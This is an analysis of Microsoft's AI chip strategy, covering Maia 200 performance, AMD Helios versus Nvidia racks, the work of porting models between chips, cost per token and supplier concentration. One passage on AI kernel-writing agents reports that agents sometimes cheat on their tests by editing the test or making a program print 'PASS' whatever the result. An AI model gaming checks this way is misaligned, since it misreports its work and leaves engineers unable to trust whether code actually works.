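All the published measurements of Maia 200 come from Microsoft. Outsiders can't rent the chip to run their own tests. *Maia 200 Aims to Lower AI Inference Costs* (DeMichillie, 2026) offers an independent analyst's opinion, not a measurement, that the chip is slower than Nvidia's best GPUs but better value for large-scale inference.

Xu and colleagues timed more than 6,000 matrix multiplications of different sizes. On large ones, where arithmetic was the limit, the chip reached up to 99.7% of its peak speed in BF16 and 96% in FP8. Arithmetic is often the limit when a model reads a long prompt. On smaller matrices, where memory was the limit, the chip used at most 51% to 56% of its memory bandwidth. Generating tokens is usually closer to the memory-limited case. ServeTheHome reports that attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, peaks at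 1.65 petaflops, about a third of the FP8 peak.

The paper tests one complete model, the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B, and reports 2,434 tokens a second for a single user on "a Maia 200 chip". The test probably used eight chips rather than one, which works out to about 300 tokens a second per chip. Each token requires reading about 16 gigabytes, so one chip, reading 7 terabytes a second, can't produce more than about 434 tokens a second. Eight chips could produce about 3,470. The reported speed is 70% of that, which fits the paper's statement that the result is just over 70% of the estimated maximum.

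The paper says Maia 200 outperforms comparable GPUs on matrix multiplication but deliberately gives no direct comparison. At the launch, Microsoft compared the chip by name with Amazon's and Google's accelerators, but not with Nvidia's or AMD's. Microsoft has not released its figures for the cost and speed of the same model on Maia 200 and on a GB300, which would settle the 30% claim.

### What Maia 200 does, and why Microsoft also wants Helios

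The table shows the work that Microsoft has described for Maia 200 and how far each part had got by its latest statement.

| Work | Status |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | running by October 2026 |
| OpenAI, MAI and open-source models | running by October 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot and Foundry | due by the end of 2026 |
| Synthetic data and reinforcement learning for new MAI models | planned in January 2026 |
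| Machines that Azure customers can rent | no date announced |
| Large training runs | outside the chip's purpose |

Foundry was already part of the plan in January, so that work has taken most of a year to arrive. Synthetic data is text that one model writes for training another. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and a training step adjusts the model's parameters to favour the better answers. Maia 200 can write the text and the answers, since both are inference, but Microsoft probably adjusts the parameters on GPUs.

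Microsoft plans to use both Maia 200 and Helios for inference, so either could answer a Copilot user's question. Microsoft may want Helios for needs that Maia can't yet meet. Azure will rent Helios to customers, who can't rent Maia. A Helios rack also has 31 terabytes of memory behind one fast network, which suits the largest models. A model with ten trillion parameters would need at least six Maia 200 trays, which would have to communicate over the slower switched links. Helios also arrives before Maia 300. Signal65's *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (2026) describes a similar division, in which Microsoft uses Maia where its software and workloads fit the chip well, and Nvidia or AMD elsewhere.

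The other explanation is that Microsoft wants several chips competing for the same work. Dighe and Levin say that Azure's operators can schedule and monitor models on Maia with the same tools as on GPUs, and can choose between the two by cost, speed or available capacity. Microsoft could then run the same Copilot requests on Maia, Helios and Vera Rubin, and order more of whichever was cheapest to run. Its plan to use Helios for its own services as well as for customers supports this explanation.

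The 2026 deal is better explained as filling a gap that Maia leaves than as competing with Maia. While Microsoft has more work than chips, it will keep all of them busy, so AMD's chips don't really take work from Maia. Microsoft also has a reason to favour Maia wherever it can. Once it has paid for the design, it pays only to make and run each extra chip, and a larger volume spreads the design cost further. AMD's chips would then serve the customers and models that Maia can't, plus any demand beyond the supply of Maia chips.

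Competition could matter more once Maia 300 is available in large numbers. If Microsoft then orders more AMD racks for Copilot when it could make more Maias instead, it will have chosen AMD on merit. If it mainly rents its AMD racks to customers, Helios will have supplemented Maia, and most of Microsoft's own inference will again depend on a single chip design, this time Maia.

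## Moving AI models between different chips

Microsoft can make Maia, Helios and Nvidia racks compete for the same work only if the same models run well on all of them. A model that runs only on CUDA can't run on a Helios rack, however good the hardware is. The value of a second vendor therefore depends on how many of Microsoft's models can move, how quickly, and at what cost.

### From the request to the chip

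When someone asks Copilot to summarise a document, the application sends the text to a serving program, which returns tokens. The application contains no chip-specific code, so it works the same way whichever chip produces the answer.

The serving program groups requests from many users, splits the model across accelerators and decides where in memory to keep each conversation's cache. vLLM and SGLang are widely used open-source examples. Most of their code is the same for every chip, but the attention step needs chip-specific versions. vLLM's *Beyond Porting* describes seven versions for AMD chips alone. An operator moving to AMD has to choose among them and adjust the batch size, the number format and the way the model is split, as AMD's *vLLM V1 performance optimization* (2026) explains.

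Developers usually write models in PyTorch, a framework that lets them request a matrix multiplication without specifying how the chip should do it. PyTorch then calls a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on the accelerator. When developers move a model to a different chip, they can keep most of the PyTorch code. Most of the work is in adapting the kernels, because they have to fit the chip's memory and arithmetic units.

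Each vendor supplies a library of kernels for common operations, and PyTorch calls the library that matches the chip. Engineers can also write a kernel once in Triton, a language with compilers for several kinds of chip. IBM and Red Hat built a version of vLLM's attention code entirely in Triton (Ringlein, 2025). It runs on Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, and its response time was within 1% of that of FlashAttention 3, a leading set of attention kernels. Hand-written CUDA kernels are the hardest to move.

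At the lowest software layer, CUDA, ROCm or Microsoft's Maia toolkit loads the kernels onto the chip, moves the data and starts the work. Maia developers also begin with PyTorch and can use Triton or ready-made kernels, according to Dighe and Levin. To get close to the chip's full speed, they use NPL, a Microsoft language that lets them control exactly which data sits in the chip's own memory.

In the table, TensorRT-LLM and ATOM are Nvidia's and AMD's own serving programs, and HIP is AMD's equivalent of the CUDA language.

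| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Maia 200 | Work needed to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | any | any | any | none |
| Serving program | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | vLLM, SGLang, ATOM | Microsoft's inference software | new settings, some new code |
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch | PyTorch | little |
| Kernels | Nvidia libraries, Triton, CUDA | AMD libraries, Triton, HIP | Maia libraries, Triton, NPL | most of the work |
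| Base software | CUDA | ROCm | Maia toolkit | installation |

Engineers also have to maintain a port. PyTorch's *Enabling vLLM V1 on AMD GPUs With Triton* describes how the 2025 redesign of vLLM changed the program's lower layers, which meant engineers had to update the attention code for AMD.

### Code that runs badly

AMD's tools can translate CUDA code into HIP automatically, and Meta uses them. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers from Meta and AMD, reports that most CUDA programs run on AMD chips after translation with little manual work, but they may run slowly. For example, a kernel divides its work among thousands of threads, which Nvidia's chips run in groups of 32 and AMD's MI350X runs in groups of 64, so a kernel designed for groups of 32 can waste part of the AMD chip.

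Another example is a kernel that checks millions of indices and counts the invalid ones. In the CUDA version, every thread that found an invalid index updated one shared counter. The MI350X does its arithmetic on eight small chips, which had to coordinate each update. When 20% of the indices were invalid, the kernel took 8.5 times as long as when none were, compared with 3.3 times on Nvidia's B200. The engineers then made each block of threads count its own invalid indices first and update the shared counter once. After this change, the kernel ran more than four times as fast as before on the AMD chip, and 1.75 times as fast as on the B200.

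The MI455X, the chip in Helios racks, runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's chips do, so code written for Nvidia chips may fit it better than earlier AMD chips. But its instruction set differs from that of the MI355X, AMD's previous generation, and Shan and colleagues say it needs different kernels. AMD can't simply reuse the ones it spent the last two years tuning.

A model moved to a different chip can also give wrong answers. Shan and colleagues describe a fault in one of AMD's FP4 kernels that made DeepSeek-R1 write fluent text while getting every question wrong on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. AMD fixed it in June 2026. In July a smaller fault remained, which a quick trial with a few users would have missed. The model scored about 80% when it handled 64 requests at once, but about 94% at other batch sizes.

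### Why inference is easier to move than training

Engineers can find faults like these by testing the model with the same questions on the old and new chips and comparing the scores. In training, a small arithmetic error may show up only weeks later, as a slightly worse model, and engineers then have to work out whether the chip, the data or the training method caused the problem.

Training also needs more software, including a second set of kernels for the backward pass and more code for adjusting the parameters. It depends more on communication software too. Meta's engineers found that AMD's was half as fast as Nvidia's at first, and they reduced the gap to 10–15%.

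The work is also less often worthwhile in training. A company can spend months tuning one model for inference because that model may serve users for a long time. Researchers start many training runs for each model they finish, and can't tune the software for every run.

*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) compared AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100 and H200 on the same language-model tasks. At the highest power settings, the MI300X reached 56% of the H100's speed in training and 84% in inference. It reached 49% of the H200's speed in training and 77% in inference.

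Training on AMD chips can still work well with enough effort. Zhang and colleagues report that across a set of Meta's models, the MI350X trained at 101% of the B200's speed on average. Tuning made training up to 1.5 times as fast as with directly ported code, and Meta now trains on tens of thousands of these chips. However, the models tested recommend content and advertisements, and Zhang and colleagues leave a full analysis of language models for later. Meta also ran the AMD chips with a power limit of 1,000 watts and the B200s at 750, so the AMD chips may have used up to a third more power each to reach about the same speed. That would matter to Microsoft, which seems to be short of data centres with enough power.

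### What a token costs

A buyer can compare chips that run the same model by the cost of each token:

cost per token = hourly cost of the chip ÷ (tokens per hour when busy × share of time busy)

SemiAnalysis used a version of this formula in May 2026 to compare AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's B200, assuming both were always busy. It estimated that an MI355X costs $1.48 an hour to own and operate and a B200 $1.95. At these costs, the MI355X needs 76% of the B200's speed to match its cost per token.

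The test used GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters, in FP8. The MI355X and B200 both ran SGLang, and each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. When each user received 18 tokens a second, an MI355X processed 1,895 input and output tokens a second in total. That is 6.8 million tokens an hour, at about $0.22 per million, compared with about $0.30 per million on the B200.

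| Tokens per second for each user | B200, cost per million tokens | MI355X, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | $0.30 | $0.22 |
| 35 | $0.40 | $0.34 |
| 77 | $0.82 | $0.66 |
| 90 | $1.08 | $1.10 |

SemiAnalysis describes the MI355X's largest cost advantage over the B200 as a 40% reduction, but the B200 costs 1.41 times as much, so the reduction is closer to 29%. Most of the advantage comes from the MI355X's lower hourly cost. At 18 tokens a second, the MI355X was only about 7% faster per chip, and at 35 it was slower but still cheaper.

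Even the MI355X's largest advantage in this test would disappear if it were idle at least 29% of the time while the B200s were always busy. A cloud that has ported only a few models to AMD runs this risk because, when demand for those models falls, it has no other models to run on the AMD machines.

### Choosing a chip for each request

To assign a request, a cloud first needs to know which chips have a tested version of the model. It then rules out those that can't answer fast enough and picks the cheapest remaining chip with spare capacity. Based on the GLM-5 figures, a company running both chips could cut the cost of overnight document processing by more than a quarter by sending it to the MI355X, but it would gain nothing by moving a service that promised 90 tokens a second.

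Some requirements rule out certain chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, which uses cost data from July 2026, AMD's MI355X couldn't deliver 200 tokens a second per user on DeepSeek V4 Pro, while several Nvidia systems could.

Long conversations are also awkward to move between different kinds of chips. An AI agent that writes software may send the model tens of thousands of tokens at each step, nearly all of them unchanged from the previous step. The serving program caches its work on those tokens, but a different kind of chip would normally have to redo that work. Keeping a whole conversation on one kind of chip is therefore simpler than switching halfway.

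Azure's shared scheduling tools for Maia and GPUs make it easy to redirect work between them, but only after someone has ported and tuned the model to run on both.

### When porting pays

Porting a model saves money if:

saving per token × number of tokens served > cost of porting

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose porting, tuning and testing a model for AMD chips costs $2 million, and each million tokens then costs $0.05 less than on Nvidia.

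| | Heavily used model | Little-used model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a day | 1 trillion | 1 billion |
| Saving a day | $50,000 | $50 |
| Time to recover $2 million | 40 days | about 110 years |

Microsoft would replace the little-used model long before the savings covered the cost of porting it. Maintenance alone could use up the saving, since $50 a day pays for only ten hours of engineering a month at $150 an hour. But models with the same structure can share most of a port, so the relevant number is the total tokens served by the whole family.

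If Microsoft runs out of Nvidia machines, it has to port models to AMD or turn users away. Each token served on AMD then adds its full profit, not just the difference in cost between the two chips. Because Microsoft is short of capacity, it may port models that wouldn't be worth porting under the formula.

Under the formula, Helios is best used for a few very popular models. Shan and colleagues expect OpenAI to be the main user of Azure's MI455X racks, which would fit that approach. OpenAI already has to adapt its models to AMD accelerators because it has its own agreement to deploy them, and Microsoft could benefit from that work.

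### Microsoft's experience with the MI200 and MI300X

Microsoft has tried both training and inference on AMD chips before. In May 2022, AMD (2022) announced that Azure was the first public cloud to deploy clusters of its MI200 accelerators for large-scale AI training. Microsoft had started testing them on its own AI work and was helping to improve PyTorch for AMD chips. The announcement didn't include the number of chips or identify any model that Microsoft had trained on them. In the following years, Microsoft built its largest training clusters with Nvidia GPUs.

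Microsoft and AMD focused on inference with the next generation. Microsoft previewed the MI300X in November 2023 and made it generally available in May 2024, in one Canadian region. The chips were also serving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the Azure OpenAI Service, according to AMD (2024). Hugging Face, which hosts open models, was the first outside customer and moved its models to the new machines in a month.

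Microsoft could run some of the world's most heavily used models on AMD two years before the Helios deal. But its 96,000 MI300 chips were little more than half of the 173,000 that Meta bought in 2024, according to estimates in Xataka On's *This Is How Many Chips Microsoft, Meta, and Tesla Purchased From Nvidia*. Shan and colleagues say that poor software and unreliable memory led Microsoft to skip the MI325X and MI355X.

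Tests of the MI300X show the software problem. AMD advertised 1,307 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format, but independent testers measured about 620, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). This made the MI300X slower in practice than Nvidia's H100, which has a lower advertised speed. The paper attributes the shortfall to immature ROCm libraries. Hugging Face got its models running within a month, but reaching the chip's full speed evidently took much longer.

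Microsoft still rented out its MI300X machines in November 2026. Zuhair reports second-hand, in *Microsoft Has Reportedly Developed “Toolkits” to Break NVIDIA’s CUDA Dominance*, that Microsoft has been developing tools that convert CUDA models to ROCm so it can run more inference on its AMD GPUs. If that is right, some of the models Microsoft wanted to run on those GPUs still depended on CUDA.

Microsoft skipped two generations of AMD's chips, so it probably has little experience running the recent ones at scale. Microsoft's engineers will have to learn the MI455X, its new kernels and AMD's first rack-scale network at the same time.

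### ROCm against CUDA in 2025 and 2026

ROCm has improved since Microsoft bought the MI300X. *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that results already differed from task to task by May 2025. In January 2026, AMD's *ROCm Becomes a First-Class Platform in the vLLM Ecosystem* announced official vLLM support. The GLM-5 test in May showed that AMD could win on cost.

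That test used short, separate requests. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) used a more realistic one, replaying 393 recorded sessions of AI agents writing software. The agents sent much longer inputs, with a median of 88,000 tokens in the DeepSeek runs, and reused most of that text from one step to the next. The AMD chip in these August results was the MI355X.

| Model | MI355X compared with Nvidia's chips |
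|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about equal to the B200 per dollar with some software, behind with other software |
| Kimi K3 | ahead of GB300 racks per dollar for part of the range, using ATOM |
| GLM 5.3 | up to 5 times worse per dollar at 150 tokens a second per user, using SGLang |
| Qwen3.5 397B | more than 20 times worse at 90 tokens a second per user, using SGLang |
| MiniMax M3 | far behind |

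The MI355X and B200 have the same memory bandwidth and similar arithmetic speed, so a 20-fold difference must come mostly from software. Quilici and colleagues calculate that running GLM 5.3 at 150 tokens a second would be cheaper per token on Nvidia chips even if the competing chips were free, because the operator would still have to pay for power and buildings.

One cause was that ROCm, until version 7.14, had no function for copying many pieces of data at once, so vLLM had to move caches to and from the CPU's memory piece by piece. None of AMD's best results on MiniMax M3 used CPU memory for caches, while Nvidia's did whenever there were more than 20 sessions at once.

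The ranking can also change quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, AMD matched Nvidia's B200 running vLLM on DeepSeek V4 Pro until 21 August, when improvements to vLLM alone put Nvidia ahead. Microsoft would therefore need to test its own models repeatedly, since a comparison from a few months ago may no longer hold.

Test settings also affect cost comparisons. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* objects that Nvidia's comparisons use FP4 and multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts several tokens ahead. AMD says that with FP8 and no multi-token prediction, the MI355X was cheaper than the GB300 for DeepSeek-R1 at some speeds. The objection is fair for one comparison, but a buyer wants each chip's best result at acceptable accuracy and will use FP4 and multi-token prediction if they help.

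AMD's best results often depend on ATOM, but Quilici and colleagues say most AI developers don't want to use it in production because it lacks too many features. In May, AMD began offering ATOM as a plug-in for vLLM (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in *vLLM-ATOM*), which should let operators use ATOM's kernels while keeping vLLM.

Helios needs software that can run one model across many accelerators, the area where AMD has been weakest. Many large models are mixtures of experts, and spreading the experts over a whole rack leaves more memory on each chip for caches. Nvidia reports that this gives up to 2.28 times the output per GPU. In July, Shan and colleagues found that none of the main open-source programs could spread experts across a Helios rack. AMD had also postponed regular public testing of the MI455X with vLLM and SGLang until October.

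AMD's strong DeepSeek-R1 result from October shows that at least one large model ran well on the MI455X by then. OpenAI and other large developers can write their own serving software instead of waiting for vLLM. Azure customers who rent Helios machines and rely on open-source software are more likely to be affected by the gaps.

### Using AI to write kernels

AI agents are reducing the work of moving models between chips. At Meta, an agent compiles the translated code, reads the error messages and revises the code until it works. If a CUDA library has no AMD equivalent, the agent can write a substitute. Zhang and colleagues also gave agents their engineers' tuning methods, which made kernels 1.6 to 2 times as fast. Shan and colleagues report that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, said he had used Claude to get the company's inference software running on AMD hardware over a weekend.

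AMD has its own kernel-writing agent, GEAK. In one case it rewrote an operation on the MI355X and made the whole model about 22% faster. But agents sometimes cheat on the tests that measure their work, for example by editing the test or making a program print "PASS" whatever the result. AMD's engineers have had to add safeguards against this, and a company porting its own models would need them too.

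Agents don't necessarily give AMD a speed advantage, because Nvidia's engineers can use them too. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* describes agents as one of the first credible threats to CUDA, but also as a possible new advantage for Nvidia. Each agent needs GPUs to test its code, and Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD has less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable capacity for internal development.

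Cheaper ports would mainly let Microsoft justify moving a wider range of models. In the invented example, if agents cut the cost of a port from $2 million to $20,000, Microsoft would recover it in less than a day on the heavily used model. Recovering it on the little-used model would still take 400 days, assuming the port cost nothing to maintain.

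## What a second vendor changes in price and supply

Microsoft could have three reasons to buy from AMD: Nvidia can't deliver as many chips as Microsoft could use, a rival offer might get Microsoft better terms from Nvidia, and Microsoft needs other machines if an Nvidia product is late or faulty. Microsoft's public statements tend to combine these reasons, though the evidence for each should differ. On the January earnings call, for example, Nadella credited Nvidia, AMD and Maia together for the fleet's "performance, cost, and supply".

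| Reason | What would show it at work | Public evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | Microsoft adds AMD racks without cutting its Nvidia orders | Both vendors have announced large deployments, and neither has announced a cut |
| Better terms | Nvidia gives Microsoft a lower price, earlier delivery or a more flexible contract | None, but the contracts are secret |
| Protection | The same models run well on both vendors' racks, and one can take over work from the other | Microsoft is testing Helios, but has little capacity to spare |

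### How an alternative limits the price

A vendor with no competitor can charge almost as much as its product earns the buyer. With a competitor, it can charge no more than it would cost the buyer to get the same work done elsewhere:

highest price for Nvidia's chip = (price of AMD's chip + switching cost per chip) ÷ AMD's output relative to Nvidia's

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AMD chip costs $60,000, including power and operation over its life, that switching adds $5,000, and that the chip does 90% as much work as Nvidia's. Microsoft could then replace the work of one Nvidia chip for about $72,000. If the Nvidia chip would earn Microsoft $150,000 before its own lifetime costs, AMD's offer lowers the most Nvidia can charge, with power and operation included, from $150,000 to about $72,000, even if Microsoft never accepts the offer. If better software let AMD's chip match Nvidia's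 output, that limit would fall to $65,000.

This only works if Nvidia believes Microsoft would switch. In their 1987 paper *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve*, the economists James Anton and Dennis Yao modelled a government that buys a new weapon from its developer and later lets a second manufacturer bid for the remaining production. The government can also fall back on an older, more expensive system. Its cheapest contracts sometimes require it to buy that older system, because otherwise the developer could safely exaggerate its costs. Similarly, Microsoft may have to buy some AMD racks for Nvidia to take the alternative seriously.

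Sometimes the first vendor wants a second source too. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, a 1988 paper by Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini, shows why. Customers who must invest in a product before they can use it may stay away for fear that the vendor will raise its price once they depend on it. The vendor can reassure them by licensing a competitor. AMD became a second source for Intel's PC processors in the early 1980s, when IBM wanted more than one supplier, and its versions ran the same software as Intel's. Nvidia hasn't licensed its designs to AMD, so Microsoft has to pay much of the cost of making AMD a usable alternative.

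Splitting an order has other costs. Suppose a vendor offers Microsoft 100,000 accelerators for $70,000 each, or $7 billion in all, but Microsoft buys 15,000 of them from a competitor at the same price and performance. Microsoft loses a 3% volume discount on the other 85,000, which costs it $178.5 million, and spends $100 million on porting and testing. Together, these add $278.5 million, or about $18,600 for each of the competitor's chips.

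However, Microsoft would recover all of this if competition cut the first vendor's price by only 1.7%, to about $68,800, because the cut would apply to 85,000 chips. A second vendor can therefore pay for itself even if its chips are no cheaper.

### Nvidia's prices and margins

Nvidia doesn't publish a price list for its racks, so its gross margin is the best public evidence of its pricing power. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the products. Press estimates put the GB300 at about $42,000 per GPU, including its share of the rack. If Nvidia's average margin of 75% applied to the GB300, each GPU and its share of the rack would cost Nvidia about $10,500 to make.

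| Quarter ending | Nvidia's gross margin |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 74.6% |
| July 2025 | 72.4% |
| October 2025 | 73.4% |
| January 2026 | 75.1% (adjusted) |
| April 2026 | 74.9% |
| July 2026 | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | 74.8% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | 71–72% |

The table leaves out the quarter to April 2025, when Nvidia's adjusted margin fell to 60.8% because US export rules stopped it from selling chips it had made for China. Otherwise the margin has hardly changed. Nvidia reported 74.6% for the quarter to October 2024 (Nvidia, 2025), well before AMD had a competing rack, and 74.8% two years later, with Helios on the market. Nvidia could cut every price by 20% and still have a margin of about 69%, so it has plenty of room for concessions, but it hasn't had to make them across the board.

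Nvidia forecast in August that its margin would drop to 71–72%, and it blamed memory prices, which it expected to keep rising. The same forecast in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) is therefore weak evidence of a price war. Nvidia also expected the margin to recover slightly to 72.5% in its 2028 financial year, according to Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*. If memory costs more and the margin still recovers, Nvidia must be planning to raise its prices or save money elsewhere. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for that year, which suggests higher prices.

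Competition from AMD may do little to prevent such an increase. Each MI455X has 144 gigabytes more HBM than each Rubin, so if memory prices rose by $5 a gigabyte, AMD's cost per chip would rise by $720 more than Nvidia's. With AMD's chips also becoming more expensive, Nvidia could raise its price without losing the order.

Nvidia's overall margin can't rule out a private discount for Microsoft. If Microsoft provided 10% of Nvidia's revenue and got 10% off, the margin would fall from 75% to 74.7%, about as much as it moved between July and October. Microsoft could be saving billions of dollars a year without it being visible in Nvidia's results.

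Vendors can also compete on performance. Tom's Hardware has reported that Nvidia increased Vera Rubin's performance to keep hyperscalers from choosing AMD. If so, competition from AMD improves every Vera Rubin rack that Microsoft buys, as well as those sold to companies that buy nothing from AMD.

Nvidia's payment terms have also eased. Its customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter to July 2026, up from 45, according to the investor Tunguz. He attributes this to buyers that need financing, such as the newer AI clouds, so it is probably not a concession to Microsoft. The Decoder's *Nvidia's grip on AI chips weakens as Microsoft turns to AMD* concluded in July that Nvidia still had considerable pricing power, and its margins since then support that.

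### Buying in a sold-out market

Morgan reported that AMD and Nvidia had sold out for 2026 by July. Nvidia expects supply to remain short at least until its 2028 financial year ends in January 2028, according to Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Q2 2027 earnings summary*. Nvidia has still raised its growth forecast for that year from 70% to 75%, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*.

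A shortage gives Microsoft a good reason to add AMD racks but little reason to give up Nvidia ones. It also weakens any threat to switch. If Microsoft cancelled an order for 1,000 Nvidia racks, AMD couldn't immediately supply 1,000 more, and Nvidia could sell the cancelled ones to someone else. Nvidia's CFO says about half of its data center business now comes from customers other than hyperscalers (Estrada, 2026). Some of these customers are neoclouds that rent Nvidia machines to Microsoft, so Microsoft could end up renting the racks it had cancelled.

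Ordering from AMD could also backfire if Nvidia gave its scarce chips to more loyal customers first. There is no sign that this has happened to Microsoft. In November, four months after the AMD announcement, Nvidia named Azure as one of five clouds receiving Vera Rubin racks.

Hood's July remark about short lead times for CPUs and GPUs doesn't necessarily contradict Morgan. The chips can be sold out for new customers while a company with a reservation still gets its deliveries on time.

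An AMD order mainly gives Microsoft a larger share of a limited supply of chips. AMD and Nvidia compete for much of the same manufacturing capacity, so a Helios rack for Microsoft may mean one fewer rack for another company. Microsoft benefits from having a place in both vendors' queues, but if every large buyer does the same, the total supply of chips won't necessarily grow.

The effect on price may come later. Once supply catches up with demand, Nvidia will have to compete for orders, and a buyer whose main models already run on AMD can shift orders to AMD much faster than one that has yet to port them. On this view, Microsoft's spending on Helios now strengthens its negotiating position in 2028 or later, though it would help little if AMD's later racks were uncompetitive or the shortage continued.

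### Suppliers that all three chips share

Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft all rely on TSMC to manufacture their accelerators. They also all need HBM, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large volumes.

TSMC takes months to make chips, building the transistors and wiring in many layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It makes Rubin and Maia 200 with its 3-nanometre process and the arithmetic chips of the MI455X with its newer 2-nanometre process. AMD therefore avoids some of the competition for 3-nanometre wafers, but not the shortage. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that both processes were still short of capacity in September, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of it. Amazon had obtained more 3-nanometre capacity for its own AI chips. Microsoft faces the same competition for wafers whether it orders more Maias or buys from a vendor.

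The next step is advanced packaging, without which the finished processors and memory can't work as an accelerator. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, far too many to run through an ordinary circuit board. In its CoWoS method, TSMC puts the processor and memory stacks side by side on a layer with extremely fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a base that connects it to the board.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July, according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* shows that the shortage could soon raise costs. TSMC is expanding, and its output may reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to market rumours relayed by Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers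 in 2027*. But equipment for the expansion takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. Intel offers a competing method, EMIB, but a chip designer would have to adapt its package to use it.

Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall, as Yang (2026) reported in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*. This should help AMD deliver more chips, but its accelerators may get only part of the extra capacity, because the bank attributes the change to demand for processors that support AI agents, which appear to be mostly CPUs. Nvidia could still package more chips with a smaller share, because total capacity is growing.

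Memory may be the worst shortage. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that the price increase had "exceeded our prior expectations" and would continue into next year, according to Manufacturing Dive. According to Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary*, the company's supply commitments grew from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly because of memory. By late October they had reached $390 billion. The memory Nvidia reserves protects its own deliveries, including Microsoft's Nvidia racks, but AMD and Microsoft can't use that memory in their own chips.

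AMD has the same concerns on a smaller scale. Kovar reports that an analyst asked Su in November whether demand would exceed supply if AMD could get more components. Su said AMD was working with suppliers to secure wafers, substrates, packaging and memory, and was trying to increase supply.

TSMC still does most of its advanced manufacturing in Taiwan. A severe earthquake or a blockade there could stop production of Nvidia's, AMD's and Microsoft's chips at the same time. To protect itself, Microsoft would need chips made by another manufacturer outside Taiwan, and none of its three sources provides them.

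### How much protection AMD provides

Buying from AMD protects Microsoft from problems that affect only one design, such as the cable faults in Nvidia's GB200 racks. If a similar fault delayed the next Nvidia rack, Microsoft could keep installing Helios.

Shared suppliers reduce this protection. Suppose Nvidia and AMD each have a 20% chance of delivering late in any year. If the causes are unrelated, both will be late in 4% of years. If half of each company's risk comes from a common supplier, which delays both in 10% of years, both will be late in about 11%. Microsoft would then face a double delay nearly three times as often as it would expect from each vendor's record alone.

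A backup supplier must also be able to deliver more when the main one fails. In *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies*, a 2006 paper on supply-chain disruptions, Brian Tomlin compared a cheap but unreliable supplier with a reliable, more expensive one. The best strategy depended on how long the disruptions lasted and whether the reliable supplier could increase its output at short notice.

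AMD has little room to make up for a shortfall in Nvidia's deliveries. An analyst on AMD's November call put its planned deployments for 2027 at roughly 3 gigawatts for all customers, and Microsoft's plans for Nvidia's Vera Rubin alone come to at least 1 gigawatt. AMD couldn't replace that gigawatt without taking racks from Meta, OpenAI or others. For now, Helios protects Microsoft mostly in proportion to the number of racks Microsoft already has. If AMD supplied 10% of Microsoft's new accelerators and Nvidia's deliveries stopped, Microsoft would still get that 10%, but not much more.

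### Measuring dependence

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of suppliers. Three suppliers with equal shares count as three, but if one is much larger than the others, the number is closer to one.

Suppose Microsoft gets 90% of its accelerators from Nvidia, 7% from AMD and 3% from its own Maia programme. These shares are invented, since Microsoft doesn't publish the real ones:

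0.90² + 0.07² + 0.03² = 0.816, and 1 ÷ 0.816 = 1.2 effective suppliers

If the shares change to 75%, 15% and 10%:

0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.595, and 1 ÷ 0.595 = 1.7 effective suppliers

Nvidia's share falls by 15 percentage points, but the effective number of suppliers rises by only about 0.5. The index would also be 1.7 if Maia had 75% and Nvidia 10%, although Microsoft would be in a very different position. If the calculation counts manufacturers instead of designers, TSMC has 100% in every case and the index is 1.0.

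The result also depends on what the shares measure. In the next example, Microsoft buys 70,000 Rubin GPUs at $80,000 each, 15,000 MI455Xs at $70,000 and 15,000 Maia 200s at $20,000. The quantities and prices are invented, but the memory bandwidth figures are the published ones. Only the Nvidia GPUs in the example are used for training, which matches Microsoft's announced plans for Helios and Maia 200.

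| Measure | Nvidia | AMD | Maia | Effective suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 70% | 15% | 15% | 1.9 |
| Spending | 81% | 15% | 4% | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 75% | 19% | 6% | 1.7 |
| Training capacity | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

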